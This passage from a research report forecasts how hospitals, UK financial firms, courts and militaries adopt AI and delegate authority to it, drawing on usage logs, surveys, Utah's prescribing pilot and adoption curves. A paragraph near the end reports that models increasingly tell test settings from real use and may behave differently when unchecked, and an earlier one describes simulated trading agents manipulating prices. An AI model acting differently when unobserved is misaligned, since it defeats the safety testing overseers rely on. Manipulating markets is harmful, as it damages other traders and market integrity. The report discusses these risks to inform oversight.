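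Chin's influence may have made things worse. Much of the audit concerns purchasing, and the auditors noted that the project's fees were repeatedly just under the amount that needed the board's approval. The project also avoided normal competition among suppliers. Champions win exceptions like these, and here they removed some of the points at which somebody might have asked hard questions. Chin left the hospital in 2015, before the switch to Epic.

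Maven and Watson both had champions and a great deal of money, and neither had a crisis during its early years. Integration is the only one of the four predictors that clearly separates them, since Maven replaced several screens with one and the Watson tool lost its connection to the hospital's medical records system. But two cases can't prove that integration made the difference. The auditors explicitly gave no opinion on whether the Watson tool's science was sound, and doctors might have rejected its advice anyway. Urgent demand for a working tool would also have given the hospital a strong reason to pay for the missing connection.

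### Why case histories mislead

As with emergency purchases, people write up successes more often than failures. Maven is the subject of a book and several think-tank studies, and the Pentagon's AI chief has demonstrated it publicly. The Watson project has a detailed public record mainly because a state university owned the hospital and its auditors examined the spending. A private hospital that lost the same amount on a similar tool could have written off the loss quietly.

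Writers also tend to choose the champion after a project has succeeded. The subtitle of Katrina Manson's recent book *Project Maven* mentions a Marine colonel, and Cukor's role was certainly important. But Work, Kurilla and Feinberg could also be called champions, and Palantir's own account would probably emphasize Palantir. With four or five candidates, a writer can find a champion for almost any successful project. In 2017, many energetic officers were running technology projects, and an observer could not easily have told which of them would later be called champions.

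Champions leave, which can be easy to miss in case histories of successful projects. Work left office three months after founding Maven, and Cukor had also left by the time it reached every command. Military officers normally change posts every two or three years, so a decade-long program will outlast several champions. Kurilla's move helped Maven because he went to a command that could use it. Chin's departure left the Watson tool without its main advocate just before it needed expensive rework. A study that records only whether a project had a champion would put Maven and the Watson tool in the same category.

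A better test would identify the champions before the results are known. A researcher could take, say, 100 current AI pilot projects, record who is promoting each one, what post they hold and when they are due to leave it, and check the outcomes in three years. Some of the projects would fail, and the researcher would know how many of those had a champion, which is usually unknown.

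## Records of actual use: routine work and delegated decisions

Usage logs show how much clinicians use a tool their hospital has bought. Vanderbilt University Medical Center, a large hospital group in Nashville, gave more than 2,400 outpatient and emergency clinicians an ambient documentation tool on January 15, 2025. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025) tracked its use until March 31.

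| Question about Vanderbilt at the end of March 2025 | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the hospital use ambient documentation? | Yes |
| How many clinicians with access had ever used it? | 1,223, about 51% |
| How many had used it in the past 30 days? | 1,032, about 43% |
| What share of outpatient and emergency notes used it? | 20.1% |
| What share of notes could it file by itself? | None |

The American Hospital Association's survey would record only the first answer. Even the 43% probably overstates routine use, because one visit in a month was enough to count.

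The team also asked why clinicians weren't using the tool. Some had Android phones, and it worked only on Apple devices. Others hadn't heard of it or had no time to set it up. Of those who tried it, some found that correcting the draft took longer than their usual method, and others normally copied forward the patient's previous note, which the tool didn't support. Some clinicians thought it unsuitable for patients with many complicated problems.

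Vanderbilt's own survey results look much more favorable than the logs. Nearly 91% of respondents said they would be disappointed to lose the tool. But the survey went only to clinicians who had used it, and the 209 who replied were about 9% of those with access.

### From approval to routine use

Two hospitals went from a pilot to a broad rollout in less than a year. Vanderbilt began its pilot in March 2024 with ten users and opened the tool to everyone ten months later. The University of California, San Francisco, first offered physicians an AI scribe in August 2023 and began a broad rollout seven months later, according to *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*. These periods exclude the time the hospitals spent choosing a product and approving the pilot.

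Routine use is slower and less complete. At Vanderbilt the number of active users rose quickly for four weeks and was close to leveling off by the end of March. Other health systems measured use in different ways:

| Health system | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | Notes, 11 weeks after general access | 20.1% |
| Inova, 14 emergency departments in Virginia | Notes, over 14 months including the pilot | 8.6% |
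| Quirónsalud, Spain | Outpatient visits, after 16 months | About 31% |
| Five US academic centers | Users who used the tool in more than half of their visits | 32% |
| Cleveland Clinic | Eligible visits to established users, after a year | 70% |

The Inova figure comes from *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026). About half of the emergency clinicians (166 of 329) used the tool at some point, but only 31 had access during the first ten months. If clinicians wrote all the AI-assisted notes in the last four months, and the total number of notes per month was steady, about 30% of the notes in those months were AI-assisted.

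*Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* (Alcázar-Peral, Álvaro-de la Parra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of outpatient visits using an AI scribe rose from 2.7% to about 31% at Quirónsalud, a private hospital network. This is the clearest sign that use can keep growing for more than a year.

The Cleveland Clinic's 70% needs the most careful reading because it covers only established users. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026) defines these as people who have used the tool at least 50 times, so a clinician who tried it five times and gave up isn't counted. Of 6,130 eligible clinicians, 4,826 (79%) had used the tool at least once. If all of them were established users and every clinician had the same number of visits, the tool would have covered about 55% of all eligible visits. The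 true share is probably lower. Several of the paper's authors work for Ambience Healthcare, which sells the tool.

Still, more clinicians tried the tool in Cleveland than at Vanderbilt (79% compared with 51%). Cleveland required training before giving clinicians access, and its contract with Ambience set targets for getting them started. Vanderbilt made training optional, and only 25 people attended its live webinars. But Cleveland also counted users over more than a year, compared with 11 weeks at Vanderbilt, so we can't attribute the gap to training alone.

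The 32% figure comes from a study of more than 1,800 clinicians with scribes and 6,770 without. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, reports that clinicians who used the tool in more than half of their visits reduced their documentation time three times as much. Heavy use may save more time, or clinicians whose work suits the tool may use it more.

These records suggest that about half of clinicians will try an ambient tool within three months of getting access, but after a year or more it may still be used in well under half of visits. All of these hospitals chose to publish their results, and hospitals with disappointing rollouts have less reason to publish.

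### What hospitals still won't hand over

Clinicians still must sign each ambient draft, but signing could become a formality if they don't read it. Logs at Inova recorded how long each note was open for editing after its first draft. Clinicians spent about as long revising AI drafts as their own (a median difference of 0.17 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 minute less to 1.55 more), although they typed 722 fewer characters. They evidently did more than click a button, but the logs don't show whether they caught mistakes.

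Hospital technology chiefs are stricter about AI in diagnosis, orders and treatment. Richard Zane, the chief medical and innovation officer of UCHealth in Colorado, told the trade publisher Becker's that AI there can recommend a treatment and fill in the order, but a clinician must click "accept" (cited in Awesome Capital, *Kill switches, guardrails*, 2026). In October 2026, technology leaders at Mass General Brigham and Reid Health, among others, were still describing AI uses they would not deploy (Bruce, *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*, 2026).

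Some refusals have more to do with security than with medicine. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25* reports that Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio held back the connectors that let Copilot and ChatGPT reach its files until it had finished security work on its shared folders. A chatbot that summarizes pasted text needs little permission, but once it is connected to a hospital's shared folders, it can expose any file that somebody stored in the wrong place.

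There is little good data on how many hospitals have gone further. The Health Management Academy, which studies large health systems, reports that only about 4% had moved AI agents from pilots into daily work. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* describes a November 2025 survey in which 12.5% of health leaders said fully autonomous AI had given them the most value so far. The survey is very weak evidence, because every percentage in the article is a multiple of 12.5, as a survey of eight people would produce, and because the company that released the results sells AI with human review.

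The current limits on delegating decisions to AI may not last. Deepti Pandita, the chief AI officer of UCI Health in California, said in Qventus' *Beyond the Pilot* (2026) that her organization keeps a human in the loop today but may not always do so. Qventus sells AI to hospitals, so it has a commercial interest in that change.

### Utah's schedule for trusting a prescriber

Utah is testing a way to delegate a medical decision gradually. A state-approved pilot began on October 5, 2026 that lets software from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The software can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), physicians' oversight loosens as the number of patients grows:

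| Patients | What a physician does | Does the software have delegated authority? |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | No |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | Yes |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Yes |

Starting with patient 101, a prescription can reach someone before a physician has looked at it. Later review can still catch a pattern of mistakes, but it can't keep the first mistake from reaching a patient.

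We can estimate what 100 supervised patients would prove. Suppose the software makes a serious error with probability p for each patient, independently of the others, and physicians catch every error. The chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean record can't rule out with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

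After 100 patients without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500, it could be 0.6%. Those rates may be acceptable for acne creams, where most errors can be corrected, but they wouldn't be for a blood thinner. Showing that serious errors affect fewer than one patient in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients without one. Using Utah's numbers for a riskier drug would therefore mean accepting much more risk.

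The weekly sample has a similar limit. If a software update raised the error rate to 1% and a physician checked 20 prescriptions a week (an illustrative number), the chance of finding an error in any given week would be 18%. Finding the first error would take between five and six weeks on average.

The thresholds are set by number of patients rather than months, so a popular service could pass them quickly. At 20 patients a day, physicians would stop approving each prescription after five days. The pilot could move from supervision to delegated authority far faster than a hospital moves from a pilot to general access, but only because the state agreed to the steps in advance and kept the task very narrow.

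Utah first let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications that a doctor had already prescribed. On June 4, 2026, the White House announced its support for Utah's prescribing experiment, and the administration is working on a regulatory route for independent "AI physicians", according to *Physicians react to White House AI push* from Becker's Physician Leadership.

### AI agents in UK finance

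Banks and other financial firms have delegated more actions to AI than hospitals have, but mostly minor ones. In the Bank of England and FCA's 2026 survey, the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire described how much their AI agents could do. DIGIT gives the shares:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% | 84 |
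| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy (a person must approve certain actions) | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can have several kinds of agent. Agents that act within fixed rules may also act without a person approving each step, so the 2% may understate delegation. If they do, at least 46% of the firms had delegated some authority. The share could be as high as 70% if no firm appeared in more than one of the last three rows.

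This may explain an apparent contradiction with another survey. A June 2026 report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to the trade news site Banking Dive. That is about 58% of all firms surveyed, far from 2% but well within the range of 46% to 70%. The surveys covered different firms, so the match could be a coincidence. But without a stated level, "autonomy" can describe both a program that files a support ticket and one that moves money.

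The most common AI agents help staff with office tasks or write code. Some 16% of firms used agents for automated messages to customers, and 34% either did so or planned to within a year. No more than 9% used or planned to use them to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a Financial Times report.

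In *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), Sheldon Mills, who led a review for the FCA, describes delegation as a change in the human's role. A person can be an operator who uses AI as a tool, a collaborator, a "consultant" who makes the decision after the AI recommends one, an approver who authorizes what the AI has prepared, or an observer who watches the AI act within agreed limits. Utah's physicians change from approvers to observers at patient 101. A bank can have people in all five roles at once, so no single label describes how much it delegates to AI.

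Accountability is one reason to keep people as approvers. British rules make named senior managers personally responsible for parts of a bank's business. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said the regulator would apply those rules to AI agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). A manager who is responsible for an agent's mistakes has good reason to want a person to check its payments first.

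Firms don't generally blame the rules for their caution about AI. At Bank of England (2026) roundtables with regulated firms, most participants saw no need yet for detailed AI rules, and several praised the existing guidance on managing models as pragmatic. Much of the caution may come from inside the firms, including from risk teams that review business units' proposals.

Many firms also lack the records they would need to justify further delegation. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had a company-wide AI policy, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and similar shares reported testing for data leaks and periodic reviews. Without monitoring, a firm can't show that an agent made few mistakes while people were checking its work.

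Some dangers also wouldn't show up in a firm's own logs. In a Wharton School simulation that the Financial Times described, AI trading programs that never communicated could end up manipulating prices by reacting to one another's trades. Each bank might see nothing wrong with its own program, and a schedule like Utah's, which tests one system at a time, wouldn't detect the problem.

There isn't enough evidence to say how long a financial firm takes to go from routine use to delegated authority, because the regulators surveyed firms at one point in time and didn't follow the same agents. Rusu's forecast in December 2025 offers a rough check on pace. She expected the first customer-facing agents to arrive "in earnest" in early 2026, and the survey published that October found that 16% of firms were using agents to communicate with customers automatically. However, sending messages involves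 much less delegated authority than approving loans. Mills expects many firms to move much further by 2030 but thinks few parts of finance will become entirely autonomous.

### Judges who could ignore the score

For decades, US courts have used software that recommends decisions judges are free to reject. Risk scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime, using facts such as age and past convictions. Most are simple formulas, much older than generative AI. Courts record both the score and the judge's decision, so researchers can measure how closely judges follow the scores.

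Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed how they set bail after the law took effect, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. The changes faded over the following years as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes by released defendants also increased. A survey asking whether Kentucky's courts used risk scores would have shown full adoption throughout, even as the scores' effect on bail decisions faded.

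Virginia used risk scores in sentencing, partly to identify people convicted of nonviolent felonies who could safely stay out of prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

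Judges in Virginia also had a reason to depart from the scores. The formula gave young people higher scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. A low rate of agreement with software may therefore mean that professionals are pursuing a goal the software leaves out, though a log would not record the reason for each departure.

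Newer studies test whether judges improve decisions when they depart from an algorithm's recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), used an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether the judge saw a risk assessment in each case. Seeing the assessment did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and the algorithm alone generally did worse than the judge.

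These results conflict, partly because the studies cover different courts, algorithms and measures of a good decision. Both studies also rely on estimates of what detained defendants would have done if released, which nobody can observe. The results don't support a general rule that courts should follow the software more or less often.

Alex Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023) uses Kentucky cases in which some judges received an explicit recommendation and others didn't. It found that a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions more likely. This is consistent with the idea that judges fear blame if someone they release commits a violent crime, and that a recommendation reduces that blame. Software could therefore gain influence over decisions without any formal delegation, if following it becomes the safer choice for a judge's career.

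Kentucky and Virginia also show that a rise in adoption may not continue. Judges in both states had risk scores and the authority to use them, and Kentucky law required judges to consider them, yet the scores' influence declined. Judges may keep using generative AI for longer because it saves them time, while a risk score gives them one more thing to consider.

### Staff who don't wait for approval

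Official figures can also understate use because staff use AI that nobody has approved, which researchers call "shadow AI". In the interview study of Australian energy, water and communications operators, only one of the 27 organizations reported no unapproved use, and it credited early and thorough blocking of AI tools. Some interviewees at other organizations guessed that 80% or 90% of their people used such tools.

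Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues heard that users of unapproved tools included engineers, developers and administrators with special access to computer systems, not only junior office staff. One interviewee admitted using such a tool to prepare a technical report. Unapproved use began before official tools arrived and continued afterwards, so approving a product doesn't necessarily get everyone to use it.

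When staff already use public chatbots, routine use starts before authorized use. If their institution then approves a chatbot and 40% of staff open it in the first month, adoption could look very fast even though many of them have only switched from a public version. Pentagon user counts could have the same problem, although nobody has published how many service members used other chatbots before GenAI.mil opened.

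Interviewees described people asking chatbots questions and using the answers themselves. The researchers found no evidence of unapproved agents acting on their own or of unapproved AI in safety-critical work. Shadow AI therefore probably causes official figures to understate routine use but has little effect on the figures for delegated authority.

Untracked AI use can also weaken the controls that delegation depends on. Staff may paste confidential data into a public service, and an organization without a log can't reconstruct how AI contributed to a document. Interviewees reported no major incident, but an organization that can't see the use may also miss some of the harm.

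The study is limited as evidence about conservative institutions in general. It included no hospitals, banks, courts or defense ministries, and Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues caution that health care and finance may differ. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks. The estimates of 80% or 90% are managers' impressions, and managers may miss what frontline staff do, especially on personal phones or at home.

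A hospital's logs record use of the tools it bought, but not a clinician's use of a private ChatGPT account. Anonymous staff surveys could cover both. In a survey of federal judges, more reported using AI at work than permitting it in chambers, but the survey didn't measure how many had used it against a court's rules.

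## Turning the evidence into forecasts

Survey results and past rollouts can produce a forecast in five steps:

1. Name the institution, the tool and the stage. "Banks will adopt AI agents by 2028" can hardly fail, because one pilot would satisfy it. "Half of UK financial firms will let an agent start payments without a person approving each one by 2028" can fail.
2. Choose a reference class of similar past cases.
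3. Read off a starting rate, usually the growth rate r of the adoption curve.
4. Adjust for a crisis, integration, a budget line and a champion, but only where the new case differs from the reference class. A rate measured at banks already includes the drag of banks' old systems.
5. Give a range, and write down which future observation would count against it.

Reference classes matter because people who plan a project tend to reason from its details and underestimate how long it will take. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this error in the 1970s and advised planners to look at how similar projects had turned out.

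### Fitting the curve

The share of US hospitals using generative AI integrated with the EHR rose from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, ln(A / (1 − A)) went from −0.78 to 0.45, so the growth rate r is about 1.22 per year, and going from 10% to 90% adoption would take about 3.6 years. At that rate, the share would reach 84% in 2026.

Two points can't test this curve. A logistic has three unknowns (the ceiling, the rate and the midpoint), so a curve with any ceiling above 61% can pass exactly through both points. Each ceiling gives a different forecast:

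| Assumed ceiling | r | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.22 | 84% |
| 88% | 1.40 | 79% |
| 70% | 2.11 | 69% |

The 88% ceiling has some support. In 2024, 12% of hospitals ran an EHR from a supplier outside the three largest, and Everson and colleagues found that about nine in ten of those hospitals neither used integrated generative AI nor planned to within a year. If none of that 12% ever adopts it, the ceiling is 88%.

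The share of UK financial firms using any AI was 58% in 2022, 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026. If the ceiling is 100%, the logistic growth rate r is about 0.37 per year, and going from 10% to 90% takes about 12 years. Calculating the ceiling from these three points instead gives 97%, but a 2026 figure of 84% would give 90%, and 88% would give an impossible 107%. An error of two points is quite possible because different firms answer each survey round.

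The estimated speed of adoption also depends on the choice of curve. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) fits several technologies with a Gompertz curve, A = K × exp(−b × e^(−ct)), which grows fastest at 37% of its ceiling, compared with 50% for a logistic curve. For UK finance, with a ceiling of 100%, the Gompertz curve gives a ten-to-ninety time of under ten years instead of 12. Yet the two curves give almost the same forecast for 2028, 92% and 93%. Short series are therefore more useful for forecasting the next survey than for estimating how long the whole process takes.

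### Why banks may not be slower

The hospital series follows one new kind of tool, while the UK series counts any AI, including fraud models much older than ChatGPT. The figures of 3.6 and 12 years therefore don't show that hospitals adopt AI three times as fast as banks. The UK series also starts at 58%, so the early part of its curve is guesswork. The fitted curve puts the 10% mark around 2015, although banks were already using neural networks to catch card fraud in the 1990s.

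Hospitals would rank as slower than banks, rather than faster, if we counted their use of any AI. About 77% of hospitals used predictive AI or generative AI integrated with the EHR in 2024, and Richwine and colleagues put the share using any AI at 81% in 2025. Together, these figures give an r of 0.22 and a ten-to-ninety time of 20 years. The 2024 figure leaves out generative tools with no link to the EHR, so the true growth was probably slower still.

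Broad measures of adoption tend to give low growth rates. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fits a logistic curve to nine years of McKinsey company surveys and gets a rate of 0.25. The fit explains only 70% of the variation, so company adoption did not follow a clean S-curve. For AI agents, the paper uses 0.85 in its top tier, which it calibrated from several sources rather than estimated from one series.

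| Series | r | Ten-to-ninety time |
|---|---|---|
| US hospitals, generative AI in the EHR, 2024–2025 | 1.22 | 3.6 years |
| AI agents, value chosen in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* | 0.85 | 5.2 years |
| US hospitals, basic EHR, 2010–2015 | 0.67 | 6.6 years |
| UK financial firms, any AI, 2022–2026 | 0.37 | 11.8 years |
| US hospitals, basic EHR, 2008–2010 | 0.29 | 15 years |
| Companies, any AI, 2017–2025 | 0.25 | 18 years |
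| US hospitals, any AI, 2024–2025 | 0.22 | 20 years |

A forecaster could pick almost any speed from this table, so the first two steps come before the arithmetic. Forecasters have little else to draw on. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) finds only a limited number of quantitative diffusion models specific to AI.

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) argues that a single curve with a fixed ceiling underestimates adoption because each wave of technology makes new uses possible. It instead models three overlapping waves, each with its own curve. In forecasts for conservative institutions, agents with delegated authority therefore need their own curve, starting near zero, even where note-drafting software is already close to its ceiling.

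### Testing the method on the past

The EHR series is long enough to check how well this kind of forecast would have worked. Suppose that each year a forecaster took the growth rate of the past year, assumed a ceiling of 100% and predicted the next survey:

| Year forecast | Forecast share with a basic EHR | Actual share | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 15.7% | 15.6% | +0.1 points |
| 2011 | 19.7% | 27.6% | −7.9 |
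| 2012 | 44.0% | 44.4% | −0.4 |
| 2013 | 62.6% | 59.4% | +3.2 |
| 2014 | 72.8% | 75.5% | −2.7 |
| 2015 | 86.6% | 83.8% | +2.8 |

Five of the six forecasts are within about three points of the actual figures. The exception is 2011, when the first subsidy payments went out. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that extrapolating a trend assumes continuity and can't predict breaks. This break was foreseeable because Congress had passed the subsidy law in 2009. A forecaster who adjusted for the subsidies would have done better, though nobody could have worked out the size of the adjustment from the trend alone.

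The errors grow with distance. Someone using the 2008–2010 rate would have predicted 25% for 2012, 20 points too low.

We forecast that 80% of hospitals will use integrated generative AI in 2026, which is between the forecasts that assume ceilings of 88% and 100%. The largest error in the table was eight percentage points, so a reasonable range is 72% to 88%. A result below 72% would suggest a low ceiling.

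### Hospitals' plans against what they did

In 2024, hospitals' plans implied that 56% would be using integrated generative AI a year later. The actual share using integrated tools was 61%.

Hospitals' plans predicted the spread of generative AI better than the earlier spread of electronic health records (EHRs) did. Starting from 31.5% and applying the subsidized EHR rate of 0.67 gives 47% for 2025, which is 14 points too low. The EHR was an expensive replacement for a hospital's central system, whereas generative AI was often an add-on to the EHR.

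A five-point error doesn't mean that most planners followed through. Assuming no hospital stopped using the tools, about 11% of the remaining hospitals must also have adopted them if every planner followed through, and about 22% if only four in five did. The published totals can't distinguish these cases because they don't track the same hospitals from year to year.

The new wording of the 2025 questionnaire may also have lowered the 61% figure, because some hospitals whose scribe was only loosely connected to the EHR may have reported it as not integrated.

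Hospitals' plans are useful for forecasting one year ahead, for tools they can already buy. They would probably be much worse for forecasting when hospitals will delegate authority to AI, because that depends less on a hospital's intentions than on what regulators, insurers and its own lawyers allow. Richwine and colleagues don't report how many hospitals planned to start in the year after the 2025 survey, so the same check isn't yet possible for 2026.

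### Will more capable AI spread faster?

All of these rates come from software that people operate. The main dispute is whether they will still apply to AI that can do much of the work itself.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society at the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They give three reasons. Where errors have serious consequences, developers can't learn everything from simulations and must test in the real world, as developers of self-driving cars have done for two decades. Organizations, laws and habits change slowly. And these obstacles lie outside the AI system, so a better system doesn't remove them. As evidence, they examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores, and found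 that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their follow-up, distinguishes deployment from diffusion. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this pattern even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In July, Narayanan (2026) repeated in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless that happens. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organization to study the bottlenecks.

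AI Futures, a group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, makes the opposing case in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. AI Futures argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not the most cautious. A sepsis model needed a committee, a contract and a training course, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. Because AI is general and in some ways resembles a person, an office can use it much as a lawyer uses a paralegal. The group also thinks AI companies, governments and militaries matter far more than the average hospital.

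Advocates of fast diffusion, as Sarma and colleagues summarize them, also expect highly capable systems to adapt to an organization, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. An agent that can read a screen and click buttons could use a hospital's existing software without a purpose-built connection. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that 7 of the 30 agents it examined already emphasized operating browsers or other graphical interfaces.

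A hospital that buys from a supplier it knows avoids five pieces of work. An agent that uses the screen would remove only the data connection and perhaps some of the training. The hospital would still need a contract and a security review, and the log-in may become harder to set up, because somebody must decide which records a non-human user can open and who is responsible for what it does.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects to using past technologies as the reference class. Even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, the post argues, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with those technologies. This objection applies to every rate in the table above. The best reply is that the rates are a starting point, and the forecast range has to be wide enough to include the possibility that they stop applying.

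### What the evidence says so far

The two camps interpret similar behavior very differently. AI Futures cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The samples and questions differ, and having ever used a chatbot is a different stage of adoption from currently using one.

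Expert surveys are also a poor basis for a starting rate, because their estimates can change too much from one year to the next. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires deployment. The second date had been 2164 in the survey a year earlier, a difference of 48 years.

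The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and organizations, found that AI had spread faster than the personal computer and that at least 700 million people used leading systems every week. In some countries more than half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. These figures count people who use AI at all, so they are weak evidence of how long an institution takes to rely on it.

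In conservative institutions, the evidence on initial adoption fits the fast view better, while the evidence on letting AI act with less human involvement fits the slow view. Hospitals took up generative AI faster than they had taken up subsidized EHRs, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the slow view. Yet they use it mostly to draft text that a person checks. Among UK financial firms that completed the full survey, only 2% had agents acting with little human involvement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that uncertainty about agents' reliability, security and trustworthiness has become a barrier to adoption.

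Better AI could reduce that uncertainty, which makes the disagreement testable. The slow view would look wrong if institutions handed over decisions sooner with each more capable model while liability rules and approval procedures stayed the same. The fast view would look wrong if agents that could reliably operate banks' and hospitals' existing software had been on sale for two or three years and nearly all of them were still used only for drafting.

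### An agent that acts alone, in four institutions

Consider an AI agent with delegated authority. The target is the year in which half of a stated group uses such an agent for a named task. If the share today is s and the ceiling is 100%, the wait is

years to 50% = ln((1 − s) / s) / r

For banks and hospitals, the early date uses r = 1.22, the fastest rate in the table, on the assumption that capable agents remove most of the integration work. The late date uses r = 0.37, the UK finance rate. Courts and combatant commands have no usable time series, so their dates are based on earlier rollouts.

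| Group | Easily reversed task | Half of the group | Task that is hard to reverse | Half of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK financial firms | Filing support tickets under fixed rules | 2027–2029 | Starting payments | 2029–2034 |
| US hospitals | Rescheduling appointments | 2030–2037 | Ordering a drug | 2032–2044 |
| US federal trial courts | Entering routine filings on the docket | 2031–2037 | Deciding a motion | Under 5% chance by 2036 |
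| US combatant commands | Routing intelligence reports | 2028–2033 | Launching an offensive strike | Perhaps a 20% chance by 2031 |

The ranges are not confidence intervals. They cover the dispute about speed but not errors in the starting shares, several of which are guesses.

The bank forecast has the best data. About 48 firms in the UK survey had agents that carried out actions within predefined rules, or 46% of those that answered the detailed questions. We started from 24%, which is their share of all respondents if the firms that didn't answer those questions had no such agents. For payments, no more than 9% used agents or planned to within a year, so we assumed 5% today. Starting from 2% instead would move the range to 2030–2037.

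Banks control their own budgets, so a missing budget line changes little, and the 0.37 rate already reflects the effect of their old systems. A crisis could speed up adoption or slow it down. A wave of AI-driven fraud might lead banks to let agents block payments on their own, while one expensive mistake by an agent might lead them to stop agents from sending payments.

If 5% of firms now let agents start payments, the fast rate implies about 38% will in 2028, and the slow rate about 10%. The regulators have run their survey every two years, so a 2028 round could distinguish between the two rates if it includes the same question.

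We assumed that 2% of hospitals let an agent reschedule appointments without approval, because about 4% of large health systems had moved agents into daily work and some of those agents surely still need approval. This forecast should be adjusted for whether the agent is integrated with the hospital's record system. Among hospitals on Epic, 86% used generative AI, compared with 66% of other hospitals. That gap equals about one year of adoption on a curve with an r of 1.22, and about three years on a curve with an r of 0.37. If Epic builds a scheduling agent into its record system, its customers should reach 50% adoption well before other hospitals.

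Drug orders have no starting share in hospitals, because Utah's pilot takes place outside them. A logistic curve can't start from zero, so the forecast needs a date when the rules will allow hospitals to use agents for drug orders. We assumed that the share of hospitals doing so would reach 1% between 2028 and 2032, and then applied the two rates. Most of the uncertainty is in when the share reaches 1%. The dates also depend on whether insurers pay for an agent's prescriptions, and a subsidy on the scale of the EHR program could bring the dates forward by two years or more.

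A clean record under supervision might not convince regulators that an AI agent can prescribe safely without it. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, which makes safety testing before release less reliable. If an agent behaves differently when no one is checking, 3,000 supervised prescriptions without a serious error are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. Hospitals could reduce this problem by continuing to check random samples of prescriptions after they let the agent prescribe on its own.

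Federal trial courts depend on a central office more than on individual judges. Their filing system took about eight years to go from prototype to half of the courts, and Common Platform in England and Wales took about ten years from its start. If a project began in 2027, those precedents would put adoption between 2035 and 2037. The early date of 2031 assumes that the courts add an agent to the existing filing system and keep the pilots short. One judge's support would barely change this estimate, because other judges are free to ignore the idea.

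Letting software decide motions would probably require new law, and every judge in the interviews with early adopters insisted that judges must decide them. The 5% is our judgment and does not come from a curve.

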